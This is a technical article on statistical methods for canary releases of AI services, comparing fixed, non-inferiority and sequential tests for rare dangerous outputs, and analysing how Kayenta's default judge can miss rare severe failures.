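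A server's age clearly affects response times, but it probably has much less influence on whether a model gives dangerous advice to someone in crisis. For such failures, differences between users are the bigger problem. If the canary goes to employees or to one region, its users may send quite different requests from everyone else's. Xia and colleagues point out that early test groups are usually unrepresentative, so they compare the two versions within each group.

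Even a moderate difference between the canary's users and other users can spoil the comparison. If the canary's users sent 30% more of the risky requests and the new version were harmless, the false alarm rate in the nine-day test against the whole service would rise from about 4% to about 21%. Running the test for longer would raise it further, because more data makes the test more likely to detect a difference that the release did not cause.

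Google Cloud recommends checking the set-up with an A-A test, which uses the old version as the canary, and says the test should always pass. With a false alarm rate of 5%, about one in 20 of these tests should fail. For rare failures, engineers would need a great many nine-day trials to measure the false alarm rate. It would be quicker to draw random canary-sized samples from the old version's past records and compare each with the rest.

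Following Kayenta's advice makes sense for common metrics such as response time. For rare severe failures, comparing with the whole service is usually worth the risk if the system assigns users to the canary at random. Teams can use both baselines in the same canary if they decide beforehand which baseline applies to each metric.

### Testing many metrics

A canary normally tracks more than one kind of failure. Google's workbook recommends ranking the possible metrics and using perhaps no more than a dozen. If any failed check stops the release, 12 independent checks with a false alarm rate of 5% each would stop 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%, of harmless releases. The actual figure is likely to be lower, because metrics tend to move together and exact tests on rare counts usually have a false alarm rate below the nominal 5%.

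The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. With 12 tests, each may raise a false alarm only 0.42% of the time. In the 18-day comparison, this cuts the power to detect a doubling from 80% to about 42%. Restoring 80% power would take 35 days. To reduce false positives, Xia and colleagues used a threshold of 1% when they reviewed hundreds of Microsoft rollouts. At that threshold, the example comparison would need 29 days to reach 80% power.

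Whether such a correction is appropriate depends on how the company makes its decision. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the rules at Spotify, where experiments have "success metrics" that a change should improve and "guardrail metrics" that it must not harm. If one improved success metric is enough to release a change, each additional one adds a chance of releasing something useless, so the tests need a correction. For guardrails, the main risk according to Spotify's *multi metric decision making* is missing a regression, and a stricter threshold makes that more likely.

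A looser threshold is reasonable when the failure is severe and an alarm has mild consequences. Davidovič and Beyer note that a failed canary at Google typically leads to a pause or a rollback, which is far less disruptive than waking an engineer at night. Raising the false alarm rate from 5% to 20% would cut the time needed to detect a doubled failure rate from 18 days to eight. If the canary still ran for 18 days, its power would rise to about 95%.

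Suppose that two in every hundred releases double the rate of dangerous advice. With 18-day canaries, a 5% threshold stops an average of 1.6 of these two releases and about five harmless ones. A 20% threshold stops an average of 1.9 of the two and about 20 harmless ones. The looser threshold therefore adds nearly 50 pauses for each additional harmful release it stops. Each pause would require someone to read about 36 flagged answers, while each harmful release would cause 100 additional dangerous answers a day until someone noticed. On these assumptions, the looser threshold is probably worthwhile. It would be a poor choice for a minor formatting error, or if engineers became so used to false alarms that they stopped reading the answers.

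### Showing that a rise is small

Even with a looser threshold, the test stops a release only if there is enough evidence of harm, so a canary with very little data nearly always passes. After one day with equal arms, the exact test would show "no significant difference" for about 99.9% of harmless releases and about 98% of those that double the failure rate.

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the release, which passes only if the data show that any rise in the failure rate is smaller than a margin chosen beforehand. In *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics*, Schultzberg says that a release passes the ordinary test when there is no "evidence of harm", but passes a non-inferiority test only when there is "evidence of no harm". Teams at Spotify often begin with the ordinary test because it requires less planning, and almost all switch to non-inferiority tests within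 a year.

Some ordinary tests also have a margin. Davidovič and Beyer, for example, describe a check that fails if a metric has demonstrably risen by more than 5%. A canary with little data still passes such a check.

For rare failures, the non-inferiority test can use the same binomial distribution. *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates* (Fay, 2022) gives the one-sided version for any margin M, written there as Δ. With arms of equal size, the null hypothesis is that the canary's expected share of failures is M / (1 + M), or 2/3 for a margin of 2. The release passes if a canary count as low as the one observed would be unlikely under that hypothesis.

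By the normal approximation, an 80% chance of clearing a harmless release with a margin of 2 requires 2.6 million responses per arm, or 26 days. This is longer than the 18 days needed to detect a doubling, partly because a harmless version produces fewer failures to analyze. A margin of 1.5 takes 75 days, and a margin of 1.2 takes more than a year. Using the whole service as the baseline shortens the test for a margin of 2 from 26 days to about 10.

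With several kinds of failure, the non-inferiority tests don't need a stricter threshold, because a release that more than doubles the rate of one failure still has to pass the test for that failure, and it will pass at most 5% of the time. But a harmless release also has to pass every test, and with 12 independent tests of 80% power each, only 7% of harmless releases would. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore divide the permitted chance of wrongly holding back a release by the number of guardrail tests. Each of the 12 tests then needs a power of about 98%, which increases the time required from 26 days to about 61.

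The team also has to choose the margin. Schultzberg argues that this is the method's main benefit, because it forces the team to state how much harm it would accept in exchange for an improvement. In the example service, a margin of 2 means accepting up to 100 additional dangerous answers a day. Few product managers would want to approve that, but a company that releases after an ordinary low-power test may be accepting a larger increase without having calculated it.

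Ratios can also be misleading. Davidovič and Beyer found that relative comparisons behave "extremely poorly" when a metric is typically zero. Doubling a rate of one in a billion would hardly matter to the example service, and if neither version fails, the ratio can't be estimated. An absolute margin, such as one additional failure per 100,000 responses, avoids both problems. If the canary has no failures, the rule of three applies again, and 300,000 responses are enough to show that the rise is below the margin.

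A team that cannot wait for any of these tests can still report the largest rise consistent with its data. Fay's method converts the binomial confidence limits into limits on the ratio R. If the canary and a baseline of equal size each had one failure after a day, the one-sided 95% upper limit on R would be about 38.

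## Checking the data continuously without false alarms

The exact test for comparing two failure counts keeps its false alarm rate below 5% only if engineers run it once, on an amount of data they chose beforehand. Detecting a doubling of dangerous advice takes the example service 20 days, but if the new version is fifty times worse, engineers want to find out sooner. They therefore look at the results early and often. If they run an ordinary test each time, they stop many more harmless releases than they intended.

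### Why repeated tests cause false alarms

Suppose the new version is no more dangerous than the old one and the canary and baseline handle equally many responses, so that each dangerous answer is equally likely to come from either. An engineer who runs the exact test once, after the 30th dangerous answer, has a 4.9% chance of a false alarm. If the engineer instead runs it after every dangerous answer and stops the release at the first p-value below 5%, the chance is 10% by the 20th dangerous answer and 13% by the 30th. Repeated testing raises the chance because a random run of failures in the canary can stop the release before the counts even out.

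With enough data, repeating the test as results arrive is certain to produce a false alarm. After k failures, chance alone typically gives the canary a lead or deficit of about √k. The test raises the alarm when the lead exceeds about 1.6 × √k, and a random lead eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of √k. Lindon and Malek note that statisticians call this sampling to a foregone conclusion.

Common metrics produce thousands of observations, and the data can be checked after each one. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, simulated 100 canaries that did not differ from their baselines and tested each one after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per arm. Two ordinary tests set to a 5% false alarm rate, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov and the Mann-Whitney, raised 64 and 57 false alarms. Checking less often causes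 fewer false alarms, but still many. In *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026), checking an ordinary interval after each batch of data gave a false alarm rate of 16.4%, where a single check would have given 2.5%.

Checking the data repeatedly can also let a harmful release pass. Suppose a team wants to show that a failure occurs less than once in a million responses. It runs the example canary for 30 days, which is long enough if no failure occurs. If one does occur, the team extends the canary to 47 days, when the 95% limit for a single failure falls below one in a million. After a second failure, it extends the canary to 63 days. Each limit is correct if the team checks only once. But a version with a failure rate of exactly one in a million has a 5% chance of passing on day 30, 7.6% by day 47 and 9.4% by day 63.

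### How a sequential test avoids them

A sequential test keeps its false alarm rate no matter how often engineers check the data. Lindon and Malek explain theirs as a series of bets. A gambler starts with a stake of 1 and, before each failure, splits the whole stake between bets that it will come from the canary or from the baseline. The odds would be fair if the two versions failed at the same rate. When the two arms are the same size, the money on the correct arm doubles and the rest is lost.

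If the versions fail equally often, no way of betting or stopping can make the expected stake larger than 1. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, the gambler could stop on reaching 20 and come out ahead on average. Jean Ville proved this limit in 1939. A team that stops a release when the stake reaches 20 has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, even if it checks after every failure and doesn't decide in advance when to finish. If the canary is worse, a gambler who learns from earlier failures will win more than fair odds allow, and the stake will grow.

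The same idea applies to estimates. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one chosen time. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each observation, with a 95% chance that all of them contain it. A simple way to build one is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error among the intervals.

Take the distribution of response times, meaning the share of responses that finish within each possible time. After n independent observations, the chance that the observed share is wrong by more than ε at any point is at most 2e^(−2nε²), a result known as the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality. Let α be the total error permitted, and allow the nth look an error of 6α/(π²n²). These allowances add up to α, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. Setting the bound equal to the nth allowance and solving for ε gives

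ε_n = √[ln(π²n² / (3α)) / (2n)]

Engineers can draw a band of this width above and below the observed distribution after every response. With 100,000 responses and α = 5%, the band extends 1.17 percentage points in each direction, compared with 0.43 for a band that is valid for only one look. Lindon and colleagues use a tighter construction by Howard and Ramdas, which reduces the 1.17 to 0.88.

### Netflix's test for whole distributions

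Lindon and colleagues developed their method because engineers at Netflix kept rerunning Kayenta's Mann-Whitney test during a canary, hoping to catch defects early. The researchers also wanted to detect changes that may not show up in an average. Netflix measures "PlayDelay", the time between pressing play and the video starting. A new version could leave the average delay unchanged but make the longest delays longer, which matters most to people whose connections are already slow.

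The method draws one band around the canary's distribution and another around the baseline's. It raises an alarm as soon as the bands separate in the harmful direction at any point. Engineers can also set a tolerance and end the canary with a pass once the bands show that the distributions differ by less than the tolerance at every point. Without this rule, the test of a harmless version would usually never end.

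In one canary, the method detected an increase in PlayDelay after about 65 seconds, with α set to 1%. At 100 seconds, the 99% interval for the rise in the median delay ran from 11 to 255 milliseconds, so the engineers knew that the new version was slower but not by how much. In another canary, a bug prevented playback on several types of device. The method compared the time between successful starts in the two arms and detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. Netflix's earlier approach would have taken 30 minutes or more in both cases.

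A fixed-sample test scheduled for the 65th second might well have caught the slower start too. But nobody knew beforehand that the defect would be large enough to show up so early, and a test that early would have missed smaller defects. The sequential method lets engineers check the data at 65 seconds and still wait for an hour if they see nothing. It raised no false alarms in the simulation with 100 harmless canaries.

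### Why this speed does not carry over to rare failures

Both Netflix cases involved very frequent events. The rise in PlayDelay was small, but it ran through much of the distribution, so ordinary plays supplied evidence of it. For a single look with arms of equal size, Lindon and colleagues give the number of observations per arm as

n = 2 ln(4/α) / r²

where r is the smallest observed difference between the two distributions that would raise the alarm. For α = 1%, this gives the following figures. The continuous version uses the tighter confidence sequence.

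| Difference r | Observations per arm, one look | Observations per arm, continuous checking | Time for one look in the example canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 120,000 | 370,000 | 29 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.2 billion | 3.8 billion | 33 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 120 billion | 390 billion | 3,300 years |

The last row is for dangerous advice doubling from 1 to 2 in 100,000. With the same 1% threshold, a single comparison of failure counts needs about 2.9 million responses per arm, which takes 29 days.

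The bands are so inefficient here because they have the same width everywhere. The sampling error of an observed share p is about √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest at a share of 50% and 158 times smaller at 1 in 100,000. Bands wide enough for the middle of the distribution are therefore much wider than the far tail needs. Because the required sample grows with the square of the width, it is about 25,000 times larger than it would be with bands fitted to the sampling error in the tail.

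For errors, Lindon and colleagues would instead compare the gaps between them, as they did with successful starts. If the old model gives dangerous advice once a day in its arm and the new one twice a day, the two distributions of gaps differ by up to 25 percentage points, which is a large shift. But each gap takes half a day or a day to collect, so with α = 1%, the bands would typically take more than 400 days to separate.

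The method also assumes that the distribution of gaps stays fixed during the canary. This is reasonable for a test that lasts seconds, but Lindon and colleagues expect changing usage to violate it when events arrive slowly. They suggest testing the counts themselves instead.

### Sequential tests for counts

Lindon and Malek's test uses only the arm in which each failure occurs, so traffic changes shared by both arms don't bias it. The simplest version starts by dividing the stake equally. After k failures, x of them in the canary, it puts a fraction (x + 1)/(k + 2) on the canary for the next one. With equal arms, the stake after k failures is

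2^k × x! (k − x)! / (k + 1)!

Suppose the new model gives dangerous advice ten times as often as the old one, and the third failure occurs in the baseline while all the others occur in the canary.

| Failure | Arm | Canary to baseline | Fraction bet on that arm | Stake afterwards | p-value of a single exact test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Canary | 1 to 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | Canary | 2 to 0 | 67% | 1.33 | 25% |
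| 3 | Baseline | 2 to 1 | 25% | 0.67 | 50% |
| 4 | Canary | 3 to 1 | 60% | 0.80 | 31% |
| 5 | Canary | 4 to 1 | 67% | 1.07 | 19% |
| 6 | Canary | 5 to 1 | 71% | 1.52 | 11% |
| 7 | Canary | 6 to 1 | 75% | 2.29 | 6.3% |
| 8 | Canary | 7 to 1 | 78% | 3.56 | 3.5% |
| 9 | Canary | 8 to 1 | 80% | 5.69 | 2.0% |
| 10 | Canary | 9 to 1 | 82% | 9.31 | 1.1% |
| 11 | Canary | 10 to 1 | 83% | 15.5 | 0.6% |
| 12 | Canary | 11 to 1 | 85% | 26.3 | 0.3% |

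The stake passes 20 at the 12th failure. An engineer rerunning the exact test would have stopped at the eighth, but would also stop too many harmless releases. At 11 failures a day across the two arms, the 12th arrives after about 26 hours on average, so waiting for four more failures delays the stop by about nine hours.

The simple version of the test also bets on the canary being better than the baseline, which is of little use if the team only wants to catch a rise in failures. If the new model is harmless, the stake is equally likely to reach a given level because of extra failures in either arm. The team can therefore lower the threshold to 10, end the test the first time the stake reaches it, and stop the release only if the canary has more failures. The false alarm rate is still at most 5%, and the alarm in the example comes at the 11th failure.

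The test can also use the whole remaining service as the baseline. If the canary receives 1% of traffic, a harmless version should account for 1% of the failures, so the fair odds on "canary" are 99 to 1. Starting with half the stake on each arm would then be a mistake, since the first failure in the baseline would lose about half the money. Lindon and Malek show that the starting bet affects only how soon the alarm comes, not the false alarm rate. They recommend starting with an even split to detect large differences, and with a split close to each arm's share of traffic to detect small ones.

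Netflix used the test in a canary whose bug would have affected about 60% of devices, and detected the fall in successful starts in less than a second. In 10,000 simulations with no true difference between the groups, the test raised 37 false alarms. Repeatedly applying a chi-squared test, the usual fixed-sample test for counts, raised 654. The first test's false alarm rate of 0.4% is well below the permitted 5%, partly because the 5% limit holds however long the test runs, while the simulations were finite.

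Lindon and Kallus built a related test for harmful events such as crashes and customer support calls in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (2024), and presented it at a conference as *Anytime-Valid A/B Testing of Counting Processes* (2025). The test adds confidence sequences for the expected number of events in each arm and for the difference between arms, so engineers can see how large a rise may be as well as whether there is one. However, it is slower to detect a rise in very small samples. With the setting from the paper's illustration, the stake in the example would be only 9.6 after the 12th failure and would pass 20 at the 14th.

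In the paper's main example, engineers at a large streaming company had rewritten part of its Android app, expecting faster playback and fewer errors, but the new code made playback crash. Support calls about streaming problems rose sharply among users who had the new code, and the test detected the difference almost immediately, though the company removed the exact times from the published charts. The company uses the method to monitor all its active A/B tests. Support calls are much rarer than playback starts, so this case is closer to a severe failure in a language model, but the defect was again large.

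Calls and complaints can also arrive long after the event that caused them. Lindon and Kallus (2026) point out in *Anytime-Valid Inference Under Outcome Delay* that a change can affect both outcomes and their timing, and can push the two in opposite directions. A new version that leads people to complain sooner but less often could look worse on the first day and better after a week. Their newer method allows for such delays.

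### What continuous checking costs

Lindon and Kallus also show how fast the evidence grows. If the baseline produces a failures a day and the canary b, the logarithm of the stake grows in the long run by

g = a × ln(2a / (a + b)) + b × ln(2b / (a + b))

a day. The stake has to grow to 20, so the wait is roughly ln(20)/g, or 3/g, days. For a doubling from one to two failures a day, g is 0.17 and the wait is about 18 days. With the whole service as the baseline, the corresponding growth rate is 0.38 and the wait is about eight days. A rise of 10% would take more than three years with equal arms. These estimates leave out the failures that the gambler needs to learn how to bet, so they are somewhat optimistic.

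A team that mainly cares about doublings doesn't have to learn how much to bet. It can always bet two thirds of the stake on the canary, which is the canary's expected share of failures if the rate has doubled. This is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the oldest kind of sequential test. With equal arms, it reaches 80% power to detect a doubling after about 80 failures, or 27 days, while a single exact test needs about 60 failures and 20 days. But half of its alarms for a doubled rate come within about 15 days. For a tenfold rise, it needs about 14 failures, or just over 30 hours.

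Continuous checking therefore mostly delays harmless releases, which have to run for 27 days instead of 20 before the team can pass them with the same power. Harmful releases tend to stop earlier than they would under a fixed schedule. Letting the gambler learn, with the threshold of 10, raises the maximum to roughly 37 days, but the team then doesn't have to guess how much worse the new version might be.

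Simulations with ordinary measurements show a similar loss of power when the amount of data is fixed. In *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025), a standard test after 100 observations has 91% power and Wald's test has 79%, even though Wald's test is given the true effect size. The paper nevertheless argues that the loss is avoidable. In Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework*, with 500 users per group, tests that allow unlimited checking had 71–77% power when run after every observation. A single test at the end would have had about 94%.

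Most of this loss comes from leaving the end date open. In a group sequential test, the team sets the maximum amount of data in advance and divides the permitted false alarm rate among its looks at the data, with most of it reserved for later looks. In Spotify's simulations, such tests had 89–93% power when the estimated maximum was correct. But if the experiment ran well past its planned size, the false alarm rate rose from 5% to 7–8%.

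Spotify considers group sequential tests impractical beyond a few hundred looks, because the thresholds become too hard to compute. This limit is a problem for monitoring response times but hardly for rare failures. When the test depends only on which arm each failure occurs in, the evidence changes only when a failure occurs, so a canary with 80 failures needs only 80 looks.

Medical researchers have long used this approach to watch for rare side effects. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* describes MaxSPRT, a variant of Wald's test. Before monitoring starts, researchers compute the threshold from the number of looks and the sample size they expect at each. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* reviews 18 vaccine safety studies, of which 61% used tests of this family. The most common schedule was one look a week. A canary for rare severe failures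 has similar needs, and its operator usually knows the latest date it can end, so a planned maximum seems the better default.

Continuous checking also lengthens a canary that has no failures. With the same setting as before, Lindon and Kallus's confidence sequence gives a 95% upper limit of L/n on the failure rate after n clean responses, where L = 4.74 is the solution to e^L / (1 + L) = 20. The limit is therefore about 4.7/n instead of 3/n, and showing a failure rate below one in a million takes 47 clean days instead of 30. The limit remains valid if a failure occurs later and the team extends the canary.

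## What Kayenta and similar tools compute, and which failures they pass

Many companies never run a test on failure counts and instead leave the decision to a release tool, which may calculate something quite different. The best-documented of these tools is Kayenta, which grew out of Netflix's internal canary system. Google and Netflix released it in April 2018 (SiliconANGLE, 2018). A Netflix engineer quoted by Kaul and Phillips expected Kayenta to make thousands of judgments a day by the end of 2018.

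Kayenta collects the metrics and passes them to a program called the judge, which returns a score from 0 to 100. Companies can write their own judge. According to Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works*, the default judge handles missing values, optionally removes outliers, compares each metric between canary and baseline, and combines the results into the score.

Suppose the new version in the example service gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 responses, while the old version almost never does. Suppose also that a detector marks every such answer and engineers have added a metric that counts them, since most dangerous answers produce no error code. After full release, the new version would give 10,000 dangerous answers a day. During a one-hour canary, it would give about four.

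### What reaches the judge

The judge receives a time series for each metric and each arm, not individual responses. Each series has one value per interval, such as the number of dangerous answers in each minute. Argo Rollouts is another release tool that can call Kayenta. Its documentation, *Kayenta*, gives an example of a one-hour run with one value every 60 seconds, so each arm has 60 values per metric. Spinnaker recommends at least 50.

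The sample size is therefore the number of minutes, regardless of how many responses each minute contains. In the example, the canary's series would have about 56 minutes with no dangerous answers and four minutes with one each. The baseline's series should be 60 zeros, but in many monitoring systems it would be empty.

### Missing values

An earlier version of Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* explains that an error counter produces no value if there are no failures. Missing data can therefore mean either a healthy service or a broken monitoring system, so the judge doesn't automatically fail a canary when data are missing.

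By default, the judge removes missing values. If this leaves no values in the baseline, it labels the metric "Nodata" and excludes it from the score. The canary's four dangerous answers then don't affect the score, and 400 wouldn't either. The judge is more likely to exclude the new version's failures in this way when the old version rarely failed.

Removing missing values also causes trouble when the baseline is almost empty. Suppose dangerous answers occur in one baseline minute and 30 canary minutes. After the removal, the baseline's series is a single 1 and the canary's is thirty 1s. Discarding the clean minutes hides the fact that bad ones were thirty times as common in the canary. With one value against 30, the rank test cannot reach significance whatever the values are, because its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/31, or 6.5%, and the judge's threshold is 2%.

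Engineers can change this by having the judge replace missing values with zeros. Another setting makes a metric fail if it has no data. That is useful for response times, which should always exist, but a metric for a rare failure would then fail for nearly every harmless release, because usually neither arm has any data.

Two other rules produce odd results for teams that track many rare failures. If every metric in a group is Nodata, the group gets an effective score of 100, so a group of safety metrics can get a perfect score without any data. But if at least half of all metrics are Nodata, the whole canary fails. A canary with six ordinary metrics and six counters of severe failures would therefore fail if no severe failures occurred and the counters stayed empty.

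Replacing missing values with zeros solves these problems but creates another. If the detector breaks down and records nothing in either arm, the judge compares 60 zeros with 60 zeros and passes the metric because the data are identical. A separate metric that counts the responses the detector has examined, and that is required to have data, would reveal the breakdown.

### Outlier removal

The judge keeps outliers unless engineers configure it to remove them. If they do, it sets a lower limit three times the interquartile range (the third quartile minus the first) below the first quartile, and an upper limit the same distance above the third. If the 1st percentile is below the lower limit or the 99th is above the upper one, the judge uses that percentile as the limit instead. It then deletes every value beyond the limits.

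For a metric that is nearly always zero, both quartiles and the interquartile range are zero, so the upper fence is the 99th percentile. If the metric spikes in one minute out of 60, whether the judge deletes the spike depends on how the software calculates that percentile. One common method interpolates between the two highest values, 0 and the spike, and puts the fence at 41% of the spike's height, so the judge would delete the spike. Another common method returns the highest value, so the judge would keep the spike. Spinnaker's documentation does not specify the method.

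In longer runs, the choice of percentile method matters less, but the judge can delete more of the minutes that contain failures. A one-day run has 1,440 minutes. If the judge removes outliers from each arm separately and at most 13 of the canary's minutes contain dangerous answers, the 99th percentile is zero by either method, and the judge deletes all of those minutes. Outlier removal makes sense for response times, where one stalled server can distort a comparison, but engineers should leave it off for counts of severe failures.

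### The rank test

The judge compares the two series with the Mann-Whitney test, which uses only the order of the values. It compares every canary minute with every baseline minute, 3,600 pairs in this case, and counts 1 if the canary's value is higher and 1/2 if the two are equal. If the versions are equally good, the total, U, should be about 1,800. If the baseline is all zeros and k canary minutes contain failures,

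U = 60k + ½ × 60 × (60 − k) = 1,800 + 30k

This formula does not include the number of failures in each bad minute. A minute with one dangerous answer counts the same as a minute with a hundred, because both rank above every clean minute.

If the two versions were equally dangerous, each bad minute would be about equally likely to fall in either arm. The probability that all k would fall in the canary is

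(60 × 59 × … × (61 − k)) / (120 × 119 × … × (121 − k))

which is slightly less than 1/2^k. Doubling it gives the two-sided p-value, and a 98% confidence interval corresponds to a threshold of 2%. Software often uses a normal approximation instead, which is more lenient here.

| Canary minutes with a failure, out of 60 | Exact two-sided p-value | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11.9% | 4.3% |
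| 5 | 5.7% | 2.3% |
| 6 | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| 7 | 1.3% | 0.7% |

The rank test reaches significance at six bad minutes by the approximation and at seven by the exact method. If the baseline had no dangerous answers, the test would therefore pass a canary that gave 100 dangerous answers in each of five minutes, but flag one that gave a single dangerous answer in each of seven minutes.

When failures are so rare that almost no minute contains two, the rank test loses little power compared with a test of failure counts. At the same significance threshold, the count test would also need seven failures in the canary against none in the baseline. The main difficulty is that a short run is unlikely to produce seven failures. The following table assumes an all-zero baseline, zeros for missing values and the exact threshold of seven bad minutes.

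| Failure rate | Average failures in a one-hour canary | Chance of at least one | Chance that the rank test flags it | Failures per day after full release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 42 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 430 | 10 | over 99.9% | 80% | 23,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 98% | 11% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4 | 34% | under 0.001% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.004 | 0.4% | practically none | 10 |

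The dangerous answers in the example almost certainly occur during the hour, but the test flags them only about one time in nine. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, about a third of one-hour canaries would contain such a failure, and the test would flag practically none of them.

A larger baseline reduces the time needed to compare failure counts, but it can make Kayenta's comparison worse. Suppose the baseline has three times the canary's traffic and 15 of its 60 minutes contain a failure. A canary with the same failure rate would have about five such minutes, and one that fails twice as often would have about ten. Even after dividing each minute's failures by its traffic, U for the second canary would be 1,725, slightly below the 1,800 expected from equal versions, because most of the comparisons involve minutes without failures. The canary that fails twice as often would therefore look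 marginally better than the baseline. For rare failures, Kayenta needs a baseline and canary of equal size, as its documentation recommends.

### The tolerance band

The judge requires more than a significant rank test to flag a metric. It also calculates the Hodges-Lehmann estimate, which is the median of the 3,600 pairwise differences between canary and baseline minutes, and a 98% confidence interval for the size of the shift. It labels the metric "High" only if the whole interval lies above a tolerance band that extends a quarter of the estimate on either side of zero.

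This band grows and shrinks with the estimate, so it does not set a minimum size for the differences that count, although Spinnaker describes it as a dead zone in which the judge ignores small differences. With precise enough data, a difference of a microsecond would lie outside it. For an ordinary metric with a symmetric interval, the band works more like a stricter significance threshold. The margin of error must be smaller than three quarters of the estimate, so the estimate has to be about 3.1 standard errors from zero instead of 2.3. This lowers the two-sided false alarm rate from 2% to about 0.2%.

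The effect on a rare failure could be far larger. When the baseline is all zeros, the median difference equals the median of the canary's per-minute values, which is zero as long as more than half of the canary's minutes have no failures. The band then has no width, and the result depends only on whether the interval's lower limit is above zero.

In the standard method, which SAS's *The NPAR1WAY Procedure* sets out, the lower limit is one of the differences, sorted by size. Its position in the list is about

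(60 × 60) / 2 − 2.326 × √(60 × 60 × 121 / 12) ≈ 1,357

With seven bad minutes, the other 53 contribute 53 × 60 = 3,180 differences of zero, so the 1,357th smallest difference is zero. The lower limit rises above zero only when fewer than 1,357 differences are zero, which takes 38 bad minutes out of 60. A correction for tied values lowers this to about 36. A longer run does not help, because the lower limit cannot exceed the median difference, which stays at zero unless more than half of the minutes contain a failure.

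If Kayenta uses this method, an hour's canary has an 80% chance of exposing the dangerous answers only if they make up at least about 1.6% of responses. Spinnaker's documentation does not specify how the judge calculates the interval when most values are zero, so the number of bad minutes needed to raise an alarm could be anywhere from six to 38. Some statistical programs search for the interval's limits numerically and can return a value slightly above or below zero when the true limit is zero. Rounding errors would then decide whether the release passes.

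Teams can answer this question for their own installation by having the judge compare an all-zero baseline with canary series that have 7, 10, 20 and 40 bad minutes. Kayenta can analyse past data, so the test would take an afternoon at most. Until someone has run it, six or seven bad minutes should count as the best case.

### The effect-size gate

A metric that passes the interval test must also change by a minimum amount. The usual measure is the canary's mean divided by the baseline's. If engineers require a ratio of 1.2, for example, the judge ignores increases of less than 20%. Spinnaker's *Configure a canary* lists the default as 1.0, which sets no minimum increase.

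If the baseline's mean is zero, the ratio is undefined and the judge skips this check, which is correct when only the new version has the failure.

When zeros are common, Spinnaker recommends a different measure, the proportion of pairs in which the canary's value is higher, with a default threshold of 0.5. The treatment of ties matters here too. With seven bad minutes and an all-zero baseline, the canary is higher in 420 of 3,600 pairs, or 12%, well below the threshold. If each tie counts as half a pair, the proportion is 56%, above the threshold. The documentation's definition does not mention ties, so the measure it recommends for error counts might prevent the judge from flagging an increase in errors. The ratio of means is probably safer.

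### How one bad metric disappears in the score

The judge divides the metrics into groups. Each group's score is the percentage of its metrics that passed, not counting those with no data, and the overall score is a weighted average of the group scores. Spinnaker suggests a pass mark of 95 as a starting point.

If one metric in a group of twenty fails, the group scores 95. This equals the pass mark, so the release passes. If the failed metric is the count of dangerous answers, the judge passes the release despite detecting statistically significant evidence that the new version is more dangerous. The Argo Rollouts example uses a pass mark of 90, so two of the twenty metrics could fail and the release would still pass.

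Spinnaker warns about this and suggests putting an important metric in its own group. How much this helps depends on the group's weight. With four equally weighted groups, a failure in one lowers the score to 75, well below the pass mark. But if the team gives the metric's group a weight of 5%, the score after a failure is again 95. A new group without a weight does not affect the score if the configured weights already add up to 100. Neither does a metric that belongs to no group, although it is still evaluated.

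Kayenta usually judges a canary several times. Spinnaker's suggested starting point is a three-hour canary, judged every hour on the preceding hour's data alone. The canary fails immediately if any judgment scores below 75, the suggested lower threshold, but only the last judgment has to reach 95. If dangerous answers lower the score to 90 in the first hour and are not flagged in the third, the release passes. Failures are also never added together across the three hours. If each hour has three bad minutes, the total of nine would be significant in a single three-hour test, but none of the hourly tests would flag them.

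### Settings that help, and a separate rule

Marking a metric as critical ensures that a large increase in it isn't hidden in the overall score. If the judge labels a critical metric High and the increase exceeds a chosen threshold, the overall score becomes 0 and the canary fails at once. The judge skips this threshold too if the baseline's mean is zero. Spinnaker's sample configuration for an error rate replaces missing values with zeros and marks the metric as critical. Neither setting is the default, so a team that adds a new failure count without changing them gets much weaker protection.

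Even with both settings, the judge flags a failure only if there are at least six or seven bad minutes. At the failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a three-hour canary would contain 12.5 dangerous answers on average, and almost certainly at least one. The chance that at least one of the three hourly judgments flags them is about 29% if seven bad minutes are required, and at best about 51% if six are enough.

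A rule that stops the release after one confirmed failure would therefore almost certainly catch this defect, after about 14 minutes on average. Such a rule doesn't need a baseline, a rank test or a score. Armory's *Static Judge Canary Analysis (Kayenta)* describes an alternative judge that compares the canary with a fixed number, and the same check can run outside Kayenta.

Confirmation matters because a detector can be wrong. The rule is only suitable for failures that the old version almost never produces. If the old model gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 responses, the rule would stop most one-day canaries of versions that are no worse, so comparing the counts is more suitable. But if an agent deletes a customer's database in the canary, few engineers would want to wait for the six more deletions needed to make the difference significant.

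### What the judge detects well

The properties that make Kayenta weak on rare failures are useful for the metrics it was built for, such as response times. An occasional minute can be extremely slow for reasons unrelated to the release. Such a minute can strongly affect a test that averages the values, but the rank test counts it only as the slowest of 120 minutes.

A shift that affects most minutes is easy to detect. With 60 values per arm and roughly normal fluctuations, the judge has about an 80% chance of flagging a shift of three quarters of a standard deviation, even with the tolerance band. If a service's average response time per minute has a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, this is an increase of about 15 milliseconds, which an engineer looking at two graphs could easily miss.

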